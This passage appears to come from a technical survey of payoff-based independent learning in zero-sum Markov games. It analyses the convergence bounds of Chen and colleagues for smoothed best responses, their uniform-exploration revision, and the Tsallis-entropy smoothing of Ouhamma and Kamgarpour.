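### Adding states and value iteration

In a Markov game, each player keeps one such pair of lists for every state, plus a value estimate $v^i(s)$ that starts at zero. Play runs for $T$ outer rounds of $K$ steps each. The values $v^i_t$ do not change during round $t$, so each state has a fixed local game in which player $i$ has the payoff matrix $Q^i_t(s)$.

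At each step, the player moves its policy towards softmax in every state, including those it is not currently in. It then acts in the current state $s$, sees the next state $s'$ and updates one entry:

$$q^i(s,a)\leftarrow q^i(s,a)+\alpha\big(r^i+\gamma v^i_t(s')-q^i(s,a)\big).$$

After $K$ steps, it replaces its values by

$$v^i_{t+1}(s)=\sum_a\pi^i(a\mid s)\,q^i(s,a).$$

Shapley's iteration would use the minimax value of $Q^i_t(s)$ here, but the player cannot compute it. Because $q^i(s,\cdot)$ estimates the payoff of each action against the opponent's current policy, the average on the right is close to the local game's minimax value if the two players have nearly solved that game. Each round starts in the state where the previous one ended.

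The preprint also resets the policies to uniform and the estimates to zero at the start of every outer round. The NeurIPS version carries both over from one round to the next. The resets matter if the agents earn real payoffs while they learn, because they return the agents to uniform play every round, however close to equilibrium they had come.

The step sizes depend on a common clock rather than on how often a player has visited a state, so the policies move at the same speed everywhere, but an estimate moves only when it receives an update. In the corridor with every "go" at probability 0.1, a player's estimate for "go" in the last state receives an update only about once in ten million steps. The policies therefore have to move at least ten million times more slowly than an estimate moves in a single update.

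Chen and colleagues call the method symmetric because neither player has to learn more slowly than the other. The players still need the same $K$, because the theorem assumes that both update their values at the same steps. The permitted ratio $c$ depends on the number of states, the larger action count and the smallest long-run share of time spent in any state, which a payoff-based learner may not know.

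### The floor under every probability

Softmax and the averaging of policies together guarantee a margin. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the values and estimates never leave the range $\pm1/(1-\gamma)$, because each update is a weighted average of numbers within it, as in the method of Sayin and colleagues. Two estimates then differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, and softmax gives every action a probability of at least

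$$\ell_\tau=\frac{1}{1+(A-1)\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau}\Big)}.$$

The first policy is uniform, so it lies above this floor. Each later policy is a weighted average of the previous policy and a softmax policy. Both of these lie above the floor, so their average does too.

Every policy pair the players use therefore belongs to the soft policy class with margins $\delta_1=\delta_2=\ell_\tau$. By the lemma on margins and mixing times, all the induced chains mix at a common geometric rate, and each spends at least a fixed share $\mu_{\min}>0$ of its time in every state. For a matrix game, the formula for $\ell_\tau$ holds with $\gamma=0$.

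### Looking back one mixing time

The players keep changing their policies, so the data come from a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain, meaning one whose transition probabilities change from step to step. Standard arguments don't directly apply because they treat the current state as roughly a draw from the stationary distribution of a fixed chain.

Let $\mu_k$ be the stationary distribution of the state if both players kept their step-$k$ policies. If the state at step $k$ were drawn independently from $\mu_k$, the average update would move every estimate towards its correct value. But the actual state and the estimates both depend on past play, so the state can be correlated with the errors in the estimates, which would bias the updates.

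The proof goes back $z$ steps, where $z$ is long enough for every chain in the soft class to come within $\beta$ of its stationary distribution. It fixes everything that happened up to step $k-z$ and asks how the state at step $k$ is distributed. This takes three comparisons:

- The actual transition matrices over the window differ from the one at step $k$. Each policy changes by at most $2\beta$ per step, adding up the changes over actions, so replacing all the matrices by the latest one shifts the distribution by at most $4z^2\beta$.
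- With the latest matrix held fixed, $z$ steps are enough to bring the distribution within $\beta$ of $\mu_k$, by the choice of $z$.
- The stationary distribution itself has moved little since step $k-z$, because it is a Lipschitz function of the policies. The estimates have moved by at most $2z\alpha/(1-\gamma)$.

For constant step sizes and a small enough ratio $c$, the total bias is at most $17z^2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Since $z$ grows only like $\log(1/\beta)$, the bias vanishes as the step sizes shrink to zero.

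The argument works only if the policies barely move within one mixing time. An example is the two-state game where the state changes only if both players choose "switch", with each doing so 10% of the time. With $\beta=10^{-6}$, the chain needs 650 steps to come within $\beta$ of its stationary distribution, and each policy moves by at most 0.0013 in that time. With $\beta=0.001$, the chain needs 308 steps and the policies could move by 0.6, so the state might reflect policies quite different from the current ones.

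The two joined corridors are much harder. When every "go" has probability 0.1, the chain takes about 7 million steps to come within $10^{-6}$ of stationarity, and a step size of $10^{-6}$ would let the policies change completely in that time. A step size of about $10^{-9}$ would be small enough to prevent this.

### Four errors that feed each other

The values, policies and estimates all depend on one another, so no one of them can be analysed alone. Chen and colleagues assign each a Lyapunov function, and add a fourth for the mismatch between the two players' values. At the start of outer round $t$, let

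- $\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(t)$ be the largest absolute value of $v^1_t(s)+v^2_t(s)$ over the states, which would be zero if the values cancelled,
- $\mathcal L_v(t)$ be the sum of the players' largest errors compared with the equilibrium values.

After $k$ steps of that round, let

- $\mathcal L_\pi(t,k)$ be the regularised Nash gap of the policies in the local game at the worst state,
- $\mathcal L_q(t,k)$ be the squared distance between the estimates and the true payoffs against the opponent's current policy, summed over players, states and actions.

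The Nash gap of the final policies is at most

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\Big(2\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(T)+\mathcal L_v(T)+\mathcal L_\pi(T,K)+2\tau\log A\Big),$$

so it suffices to make the first three errors small. Write $\phi=\mu_{\min}\ell_\tau$ for the lowest long-run frequency of any state-action pair. With constant step sizes, and after the first $z$ steps of a round,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(t+1)&\le\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(t)+2\sqrt{\mathcal L_q(t,K)},\\
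\mathcal L_v(t+1)&\le\gamma\,\mathcal L_v(t)+4\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(t)+4\mathcal L_\pi(t,K)+2\sqrt{\mathcal L_q(t,K)}+6\tau\log A,\\
\mathcal L_\pi(t,k+1)&\le\big(1-\tfrac34\beta\big)\mathcal L_\pi(t,k)+C_1\beta^2+\frac{C_2}{\ell_\tau^2}\,\beta\,\mathcal L_q(t,k)+C_3\,\beta\,\mathcal L_{\rm sum}(t)^2,\\
\mathcal L_q(t,k+1)&\le(1-\phi\alpha)\,\mathcal L_q(t,k)+\tfrac14\beta\,\mathcal L_\pi(t,k)+C_4z^2\alpha^2,
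\end{aligned}$$

where the last two hold on average, given the history up to the start of the round, and the constants do not depend on the step sizes.

In each line, one error shrinks on its own and the others increase it. The mismatch $\mathcal L_{\rm sum}$ shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round because only discounted future values contribute to it. The value error shrinks at the same rate because the update approximates Shapley's iteration, which is a $\gamma$-contraction. The policy error falls because smoothed best responses reduce the regularised gap in any zero-sum game. The terms added to it come from the finite step size, estimation errors and a local game that is not quite zero-sum. The estimates approach their targets at rate $\phi\alpha$, but those targets move as the opponent learns.

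The floor $\ell_\tau$ also has a second use. The slope of the entropy goes to infinity as a probability approaches zero, so near the edge even a tiny policy step could change the regularised gap a lot. Above the floor, the slope changes at a rate of at most $1/\ell_\tau$, which limits how much a discrete step can change the gap. This argument introduces the factor $1/\ell_\tau^2$ in the third line and another factor of $1/\ell_\tau$ inside $C_1$.

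In the preprint, Chen and colleagues describe and reject the obvious way to separate the inequalities, which is to replace $\mathcal L_\pi$ in the last line by its largest possible value. This leaves an error in $\mathcal L_q$ proportional to $c$, which no number of steps removes. Shrinking $c$ to zero during learning would remove the error but worsen the convergence rate. They instead proceed as follows.

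1. They add the last two inequalities. If $c$ is small enough, the drift $\phi\alpha$ absorbs the term with $1/\ell_\tau^2$. At the end of a round, both $\mathcal L_\pi$ and $\mathcal L_q$ are then at most a constant times $\mathcal L_{\rm sum}^2$, plus terms that vanish as $K$ grows and the steps shrink.
2. They put this bound on $\mathcal L_\pi$ back into the last inequality. There it carries a factor $\beta$ against a drift of $\phi\alpha$, so the new bound on $\mathcal L_q$ is proportional to $c\,\mathcal L_{\rm sum}^2$.
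3. They take the square root and insert it in the first inequality. The mismatch now shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt c$, and a small enough $c$ keeps this at or below $(1+\gamma)/2$.
4. With the mismatch under control, bounds on the other three errors follow in turn.

The second step is essential because, with two actions per player and $\tau=1$, using the bound from the first step directly would give a factor of $\gamma+16$ instead of a factor below 1. The first step determines the size of the ratio $c$, since the drift can absorb the $1/\ell_\tau^2$ term only if $c$ is at most of order $\phi\,\ell_\tau^2=\mu_{\min}\ell_\tau^3$.

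Chen and colleagues obtain a convergence rate by tracking the mismatch as a separate error. The truncated Lyapunov function of Sayin and colleagues could not provide such a rate.

### The finite-sample theorem

If both players follow the algorithm with constant step sizes, a small enough ratio $c$ and at least $z$ steps per round, the expected Nash gap of their final policies is at most the sum of four terms, up to absolute constants. Here $S$ is the number of states, and $B'$ bounds the possible errors at the start of each round.

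| Error term | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | $\dfrac{A^2T}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(\dfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)^{T-1}$ | More outer rounds |
| Optimisation | $\dfrac{A^2B'\sqrt{K-z}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4}\Big(1-\dfrac\beta2\Big)^{(K-z-1)/2}$ | More steps per round |
| Statistical | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,c}\;z^2\sqrt{\alpha}$ | Smaller steps |
| Smoothing bias | $\dfrac{\tau\log A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | A lower temperature |

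The value-iteration error is the error that would remain if the players solved every local game perfectly. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=1$ and two actions, it takes only about 320 rounds to bring this error to 0.1. The optimisation error arises because the players have not fully solved each local game when the round ends. The statistical error comes from random payoffs and state visits, and the bias comes from playing softmax responses instead of best responses.

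The statistical error is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, whereas the corresponding term in a matrix game is proportional to $\alpha$. The difference comes from the mismatch between the players' values, which grows with the square root of $\mathcal L_q$. To halve this error, the players need steps a quarter as large and about four times as many of them, which gives a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms.

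This bound shows how strongly the method depends on exploration. Bringing the statistical error down to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps that grows like

$$\frac{z^4}{c^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors of $S$, $A$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doubling the mixing time multiplies the bound by 16, and $c$ has to be at most of order $\mu_{\min}\ell_\tau^3$. In the two-state game that changes by agreement, $z$ grows like $\ell_\tau^{-2}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ shrinks like $\ell_\tau^2$, so the bound grows like $\ell_\tau^{-23}$. The notation $z=O(\log(1/\beta))$ in the theorem conceals most of this, since it treats the margin as a constant.

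In the matrix game the players approach the Nash distribution, but the theorem does not show that they approach the equivalent point of a Markov game with entropy bonuses. To approach that point, each player would have to include both players' entropies in its value estimates, and it cannot estimate the opponent's entropy without seeing the opponent's actions.

Chen and colleagues also bound how quickly a player learns to exploit a stationary opponent. The bound has the same form, with an error that falls like $1/\sqrt K$ down to a smoothing bias. Like Sayin and colleagues, they use a dummy opponent in the proof. The assumption of an irreducible chain must therefore also hold in the game against the dummy, a condition the corollary omits. If the opponent always chooses "stay" in the two-state game, the learner never leaves its starting state and cannot learn a best response in the other one.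 Sayin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the opponent to give every action positive probability.

### Experiments on the smoothing bias

The simulations in the NeurIPS paper concern matrix games only. The main one changes a single entry of rock-paper-scissors, so that player 1's payoffs are

$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}N&1&-1\\-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $N$ above 3, the only equilibrium has player 1 choosing its actions with probabilities $(1/3,2/3,0)$ and player 2 with $(0,2/3,1/3)$. Each player gives one action zero probability, which a softmax policy cannot do. Chen and colleagues ran the learning rule 100 times for 2,000 rounds each, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.01$, and averaged the Nash gap over the runs. The gap levelled off at a positive value that increased with temperature.

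With $N=100$ and $\tau=0.1$, direct calculation gives a Nash gap of about 0.045 for the Nash distribution of this game. The general bound $2\tau\log A$ gives 0.22, about five times as much. At low temperatures the gap is roughly $0.46\,\tau$, so the bound's linear dependence on $\tau$ is correct for this game. The bias can be far smaller in games where one action is clearly best for each player. For example, a player whose two actions always earn 1 and 0 loses only 0.00005 at $\tau=0.1$.

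The experiment differs from the theorem's setting. The players apply softmax to estimates that they have rescaled to length 1, so the effective temperature varies with the size of the estimates. The step sizes are also much larger than the theorem permits. With three actions and $\tau=0.5$, the theorem requires a ratio $c$ of about $10^{-8}$, but the simulations used 0.02.

Two further experiments compared smoothed best responses with optimistic multiplicative weights when players received exact payoffs instead of samples. Optimistic multiplicative weights is a standard method that converges in its last iterate when feedback is exact. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the two methods were about equally fast, and smoothed best responses were steadier. Smoothing causes no bias in that game because the equilibrium is uniform. In the modified game with $N=100$, only optimistic multiplicative weights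 converged to a gap of zero.

### The exponential cost of softmax

A lower temperature removes the bias but lowers the floor exponentially. The table shows the effect on the theorem's bound for matrix games with two actions per player. Its last column gives the number of rounds after which the bound guarantees an expected regularised gap below 0.2.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Floor $\ell_\tau$ | Bound on the bias | Largest permitted ratio $c$ | Rounds |
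|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.39 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.69 | $9\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{18}$ |
| 0.2 | 0.000045 | 0.28 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $3\times10^{34}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.14 | $3\times10^{-29}$ | $2\times10^{61}$ |

The number of rounds grows like $\ell_\tau^{-6}$. These figures are upper bounds, and the simulations suggest that learning is usually much faster. Still, exploring too rarely is a real danger. At $\tau=0.1$, a player whose estimates for two actions are −1 and 1 would eventually try the first action about once in 500 million rounds. If the opponent meanwhile changes its policy so that the first action becomes better, the player has almost no chance of noticing. Chen and colleagues do not prove that their learners ever get stuck for this long in a zero-sum game.

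In a Markov game, the discount factor lowers the floor further. It increases the bias, which requires a lower temperature, and it widens the range of the estimates, which lowers the floor at any given temperature. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two actions, the constants in the proof require a temperature of about $6\times10^{-5}$ to guarantee a bias of at most 0.1, which puts the floor at around $10^{-149{,}000}$.

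Chen and colleagues presented the result more favourably in the preprint. They claimed in its abstract the first $1/\varepsilon^2$ sample complexity for payoff-based independent learning, "up to a smoothing bias", and pointed out that single-agent Q-learning has a rate of the same order. The claim holds for a fixed temperature, since quadrupling the samples halves the part of the gap that exceeds the bias. But reaching a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ requires lowering the temperature in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which makes the factor in front of $1/\varepsilon^2$ grow exponentially. In the preprint's matrix-game section, they described the ratio $c$ as a multiplicative constant that does not affect the rate.

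The abstract of the NeurIPS version no longer mentions the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. In that version, Chen and colleagues state that finding a Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, in both matrix games and Markov games. They still kept softmax exploration because they wanted the learning rule to stay natural.

Their proposed fix also changed. In the preprint, they proposed a temperature that falls during learning, as in the work of Sayin and colleagues, but warned that this would be hard to analyse because nobody had done so even for single-agent Q-learning. In the NeurIPS version, they proposed better exploration instead. In a longer version of the paper, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a polynomial bound a critical limitation of the conference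 result. They obtain a polynomial bound by making the players explore more, and Ouhamma and Kamgarpour obtain another by replacing the entropy with a different regulariser.

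## Mixing in uniform exploration (Chen and co-authors, 2024)

The sample bound for smoothed best responses grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$ because softmax players at a low temperature almost never try an action that looks bad. In the longer version of their paper, from September 2024, Chen and colleagues instead have players move towards a mixture of softmax and uniform play, which lowers the bound to the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ in both matrix games and Markov games. In Markov games, however, this rate holds only if the least-visited state keeps a fixed share of the visits as the margin shrinks. The 2026 revision, retitled *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, has a stronger assumption that ensures this.

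### One changed line

The softmax response $\sigma_\tau(q)$ becomes

$$\sigma_\tau^{\bar\varepsilon}(q)=\bar\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{Unif}+(1-\bar\varepsilon)\,\sigma_\tau(q),$$

where $\mathrm{Unif}$ gives every action the same probability. The updates of the payoff estimates and the state values stay as they were. Daskalakis and colleagues used the same kind of mixing in their ε-greedy policies.

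The mixed response gives every action probability at least $\bar\varepsilon/A$, where $A$ is the larger action count. Averaging the policies preserves this lower bound, as it does with softmax alone, so every policy has a margin $\ell\ge\bar\varepsilon/A$. Chen and colleagues set $\bar\varepsilon=\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ with two actions, the margin is about 0.05, compared with the 2 in a billion that softmax alone guaranteed. A player who has wrongly judged an action to be bad still tries it at least once in 20 rounds on average.

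Mixing in uniform exploration reduces reward most in easy games. A player whose two actions always earn 1 and 0 loses about 0.05 per round at $\tau=0.1$, a thousand times as much as with softmax alone. The Nash gap in the theorems includes this loss, since it is computed for the policies that the players actually use.

The proof shows why $\bar\varepsilon=\tau$ is a sensible choice. It tracks the entropy-regularised Nash gap, which changes steeply where some probabilities are small. Chen and colleagues bound the error that uniform play adds to this gap by $8\bar\varepsilon(\tau/\ell+A)$, which is at most $8A(\tau+\bar\varepsilon)$ because $\ell\ge\bar\varepsilon/A$. Lowering $\bar\varepsilon$ below $\tau$ could at best halve this last bound, and it would shrink the margin in proportion. Raising $\bar\varepsilon$ above $\tau$ would increase the bound.

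### The matrix-game theorem

Write $c=\beta/\alpha$ for the ratio of the policy step to the estimate step, as before. If $c\le\ell/2$ and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the expected Nash gap after $K$ rounds is at most

$$20\sqrt A\,K(1-\beta)^K+\frac{2A\alpha}{\tau}+\frac{32A^{3/2}\sqrt\alpha}{\tau^{3/2}}+\frac{40A^3c}{\tau^2}+18A\tau .$$

This result bounds the ordinary Nash gap, and the temperature appears in the bound only as powers. The first term is what remains of the starting error, the third and fourth come from errors in the payoff estimates, and the last combines the biases from smoothing and uniform play.

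The squared estimation error, summed over players and actions, satisfies

$$\mathcal L_q(k+1)\le(1-\ell\alpha)\,\mathcal L_q(k)+16\alpha^2+\frac{24A^2\beta^2}{\alpha\ell}.$$

Its square root therefore settles at or below $4\sqrt{\alpha/\ell}+5Ac/\ell$. The first term comes from sampling noise. The second comes from lag, since the opponent's policy keeps changing while the estimate of a rare action catches up at a rate of only $\ell\alpha$. Softmax can magnify an error in the estimates by a factor of up to $1/\tau$, so both terms are divided by $\tau$ in the bound on the Nash gap. With $\ell\ge\tau/A$, this gives terms of order $\tau^{-3/2}$ and $\tau^{-2}$.

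Chen and colleagues rejected this approach in their 2023 preprint because the lag never disappears while $c$ is fixed. Now that the temperature has to fall with $\varepsilon$ anyway, the approach gives a better rate than their earlier proof. Inserting the new margin into the step-size conditions of the earlier theorem would require $c$ of order $\tau^4$ and about $\varepsilon^{-9}$ rounds.

### Balancing the errors

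To reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, Chen and colleagues make each of the five terms at most $\varepsilon/5$.

| Quantity | Term that determines it | Choice | Order in $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature $\tau$ | $18A\tau$ | $\varepsilon/(90A)$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Step-size ratio $c$ | $40A^3c/\tau^2$ | $\varepsilon\tau^2/(200A^3)$ | $\varepsilon^3$ |
| Estimate step $\alpha$ | $32A^{3/2}\sqrt\alpha/\tau^{3/2}$ | $\varepsilon^2\tau^3/(25{,}600A^3)$ | $\varepsilon^5$ |
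| Policy step $\beta=c\alpha$ | follows from the two above | $\varepsilon^3\tau^5/(5{,}120{,}000A^6)$ | $\varepsilon^8$ |

The term $2A\alpha/\tau$ is then far below its share of the error. The starting error fades after about $1/\beta$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of rounds is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$ and grows as $A^{11}$ with the number of actions.

Keeping the margin separate from the temperature shows where the exponent comes from. Apart from the action counts, the noise requires $\alpha\sim\varepsilon^2\tau^2\ell$ and the lag requires $c\sim\varepsilon\tau\ell$, so

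$$\beta\sim\varepsilon^3\,\tau^3\,\ell^2 .$$

The target accuracy contributes three powers of $\varepsilon$, the falling temperature three more, and the shrinking margin the last two.

For two actions per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires a temperature of about 0.00056 and guarantees the target after roughly $10^{30}$ rounds, compared with around $10^{155}$ for softmax alone. Both figures are far too large to predict running times. The bias term is also loose. It equals 3.6 at $\tau=0.1$, but the Nash gap cannot exceed 2 in any matrix game with these payoffs, so the theorem gives no information at temperatures above about 0.056. Chen and colleagues say that the bounds are unlikely to be optimal.

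### The Markov-game theorem

In a Markov game the players use the mixed response in every state and otherwise follow the earlier algorithm, with $T$ outer rounds of $K$ steps each. As before, $S$ is the number of states, $\mu_{\min}$ the rarest state's share of time and $z$ the mixing time at accuracy $\beta$. If $c\le\mu_{\min}\tau/(2A)$ and $K\ge z$, the expected Nash gap of the final policies is, up to an absolute constant, at most

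$$\begin{aligned}
&\frac{T\gamma^{T-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt S\,A^{5/2}\,c}{\mu_{\min}\,\tau^2(1-\gamma)^4}+\frac{A^{3/2}z\sqrt\alpha}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}\;\tau^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^4}\\
&\quad+\frac{\sqrt S\,A^{3/2}K(1-\beta)^K}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4}+\frac{A\tau}{(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{A^2\beta}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the error of value iteration. Each round now multiplies it by almost $\gamma$, compared with $(1+\gamma)/2$ in the softmax theorem, because the bound on the estimates no longer involves the mismatch between the players' values. With $\gamma=0.9$, this term falls to 0.1 after about 110 rounds.

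The lag and the noise have the same form as in a matrix game, with $\mu_{\min}$ next to the margin. Repeating the balance gives, apart from factors of $S$, $A$ and $1-\gamma$,

$$\tau\sim\varepsilon,\qquad c\sim\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^3,\qquad \alpha\sim\frac{\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^5}{z^2},\qquad \beta\sim\frac{\mu_{\min}^2\varepsilon^8}{z^2}.$$

The number of samples is therefore of order $z^2\mu_{\min}^{-2}\varepsilon^{-8}$, since the outer rounds add only a logarithmic factor. If $\mu_{\min}$ and the mixing rate are fixed properties of the game, this gives the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ in the theorem. The dependence on the discount factor is much steeper and works out to $(1-\gamma)^{-27}$ steps per round, a factor of $10^{27}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

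The players must choose their step sizes in advance for one value of $\varepsilon$, and as before the choice depends on $\mu_{\min}$.

### When the rarest state gets rarer

In the September 2024 version, as in the conference paper, Chen and colleagues assume only that some pair of policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Under that assumption, $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest stationary probability of any state under any policy pair the margin allows. Lowering the margin admits more pairs, some of which visit some states less often, so $\mu_{\min}$ generally falls as $\varepsilon$ falls. Treating it as a constant therefore hides part of the effect of lowering the margin.

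In the four-state corridor, where play advances only if both players choose "go", the last state's share is roughly the cube of the probability of advancing. At $\tau=0.1$ the margin is 0.05, so two players who both try to avoid "go" still advance with probability 0.0025 and are in the last state about once in 64 million steps. Each halving of the temperature divides that share by about 64. So $\mu_{\min}$ is of order $\varepsilon^6$, and $\mu_{\min}^{-2}\varepsilon^{-8}$ becomes $\varepsilon^{-20}$. Halving the target gap then multiplies the number of samples by about a million, compared with 256 if $\mu_{\min}$ were constant.

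The mixing time can grow too. In the corridor, the pairs that nearly always choose "go" mix most slowly, because play then cycles through the four states almost periodically and takes about $1/\tau$ steps to reach a point where its state depends little on where it started. The table gives the same calculation for two of the earlier games. In the coin game variant, Play leads to Rest exactly when player 1 shows heads, and Rest always leads back to Play.

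| Game | Smallest share $\mu_{\min}$ | Longest mixing time | $\mu_{\min}^{-2}\varepsilon^{-8}$ | With the factor $z^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game variant | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $\varepsilon^{-12}$ |
| Two states that change by agreement | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-12}$ | $\varepsilon^{-16}$ |
| Four-state corridor | $\varepsilon^6$ | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-20}$ | $\varepsilon^{-22}$ |

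All of these bounds are polynomial, so uniform exploration removes the exponential dependence even when only one good pair exists. But the exponent depends on the game, and each extra state in the corridor adds 4 to it.

These are worst cases over all policies the margin permits. Two learners with opposed interests would rarely both avoid "go" for long, because a last state that is bad for one is good for the other. If only one player avoids it, the share of the last state is of order $\varepsilon^3$, and the same balance gives $\varepsilon^{-14}$ before the mixing factor. A proof of this rate would have to show that the learners stay away from the bad pairs, and the theorem contains no such argument.

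### The stronger assumption

In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues assume that every pair of deterministic stationary policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain, which they present as a way to ensure sufficient exploration. They probably made this change because of the problem above, since they state explicitly in their new mixing lemma that its constants depend only on the transition probabilities and the numbers of states and actions, not on the margin.

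A short argument shows why deterministic policies are enough. Take any pair $\pi$ of stationary policies, and in each state pick the most likely action of each player. Each of these has probability at least $1/A$, so the players take the two together with probability at least $1/A^2$. The picked actions form a deterministic pair $d$, and therefore

$$P_\pi(s,s')\ge\frac{1}{A^2}\,P_d(s,s')$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$. There are only finitely many deterministic pairs, so some number of steps $r$ is enough for each of their chains to go from any state to any other. If $p$ is the smallest probability of such a move in $r$ steps over all deterministic pairs, then

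$$P_\pi^r(s,s')\ge\frac{p}{A^{2r}}>0 .$$

This number gives a lower bound on every state's share and also bounds the mixing time. The original lemma compared every policy pair with one benchmark, and a pair might match that benchmark only as often as its margin required. Here every pair puts a large weight on some deterministic pair that mixes, even if its margin is zero.

The assumption excludes all three games in the table because players who always show tails, always choose "stay" or always choose "stop" never leave their state. The corridor also violates it because players who always choose "go" produce a chain of period four. Suppose instead that in each of the corridor's first three states, a random move replaces the players' choices 10% of the time and advances play in half of those cases. The probability of advancing then lies between 0.05 and 0.95 under every policy, and the last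 state is visited at least once every 8,421 steps on average, however small the exploration margin. The exponent in $\varepsilon$ stays at 8, although $\mu_{\min}^{-2}$ still multiplies the bound by about 70 million.

Under the new assumption, the players could not avoid any state even if they cooperated. Exploration then only has to make them try every action in the states they reach anyway, but softmax alone would still do this too slowly.

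One can check irreducibility without listing all the deterministic pairs by looking, for each target state, for a set of other states in which the players can always choose actions that keep play inside the set. The condition holds if no target has such a set.

Zhang compares the assumption with the uniform hitting time used in related work and notes that the assumption also requires aperiodicity. This rules out the original coin game, whose hitting time is 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that treating the noise differently, using the Poisson equation of the Markov chain, might make aperiodicity unnecessary, and leave this for future work.

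The new assumption implies a common mixing rate for all policies, so the change gives up an advantage that Chen and colleagues emphasised in 2023. They now describe such assumptions as standard, even in proofs that single-agent methods converge in the limit.

### Learning a best response to a fixed opponent

If the opponent plays a fixed stationary policy, a player who follows the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best-response value after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds in expectation, averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. Chen and colleagues derive it directly from the Markov-game theorem.

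The earlier version of this result also had to assume that the game against the fixed opponent has a good policy, which the stronger assumption makes unnecessary. If the learner plays a deterministic policy, pairing it with the opponent's most likely action in each state gives a deterministic joint policy, and the actual transition probabilities are at least $1/A$ times those under this joint policy. The learner's chain is therefore irreducible and aperiodic for any fixed opponent policy, even one that never takes some actions.

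In the coin-matching game, always showing heads against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time earns 0.7 per round. At a fixed temperature, with $\tau=\bar\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner settles on heads about 93% of the time and earns about 0.674. Most of the shortfall comes from the uniform play, since softmax alone would earn about 0.693.

Chen and colleagues say that the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ bound is far from tight here. The learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the algorithm becomes a noisy, smoothed form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They expect a separate analysis of this case to give a faster rate.

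## Tsallis-entropy smoothing (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, AAAI 2026)

Mixing in uniform play is one way to keep a softmax learner exploring. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, instead replace the Shannon entropy behind softmax with Tsallis entropy, under which the probability of a bad-looking action falls only as the square of the temperature. Like Chen and colleagues (2023), they assume a single well-behaved pair of policies, and they state a sample complexity of $\varepsilon^{-80}$ for every game that has one. The rate is polynomial, as they claim, but its exponent has to depend on the game.

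### The regulariser and its best response

Tsallis entropy comes from statistical physics. For a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 it is $(\sum_a w_a^\alpha-1)/(1-\alpha)$, which approaches Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ tends to 1. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour take $\alpha=1/2$ and rescale it to $H(w)=4\sum_a\sqrt{w_a}$. Their parameter $\eta$ is the inverse of the temperature, so with $\tau=1/\eta$ the smoothed best response to estimates $q$ is

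$$\mathrm{Ts}_\tau(q)=\arg\max_w\Big\{\sum_a w_a\,q(a)+4\tau\sum_a\sqrt{w_a}\Big\}.$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The sum $q(a)+2\tau/\sqrt{w_a}$ therefore has the same value $x$ for every action, which gives

$$w_a=\frac{4\tau^2}{(x-q(a))^2}.$$

A player chooses $x$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The action with the highest estimate has a probability between $1/A$ and 1, so $x$ exceeds that estimate by at least $2\tau$ and at most $2\tau\sqrt A$, and the player can find $x$ numerically.

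Near zero, the slope of the entropy bonus decides how much an inferior action gets. If an action's estimate is $\Delta$ below the best, the bonus slope has to make up the difference. The slope of Shannon entropy grows only like $\log(1/w)$, so $w$ must fall to about $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. The slope here is $2\tau/\sqrt w$, which reaches $\Delta$ when $w$ is about $4\tau^2/\Delta^2$. For two actions with estimates 1 and 0, the inferior one has these probabilities:

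| Temperature $\tau$ | Softmax (Shannon) | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.0083 |
| 0.01 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 0.00038 |

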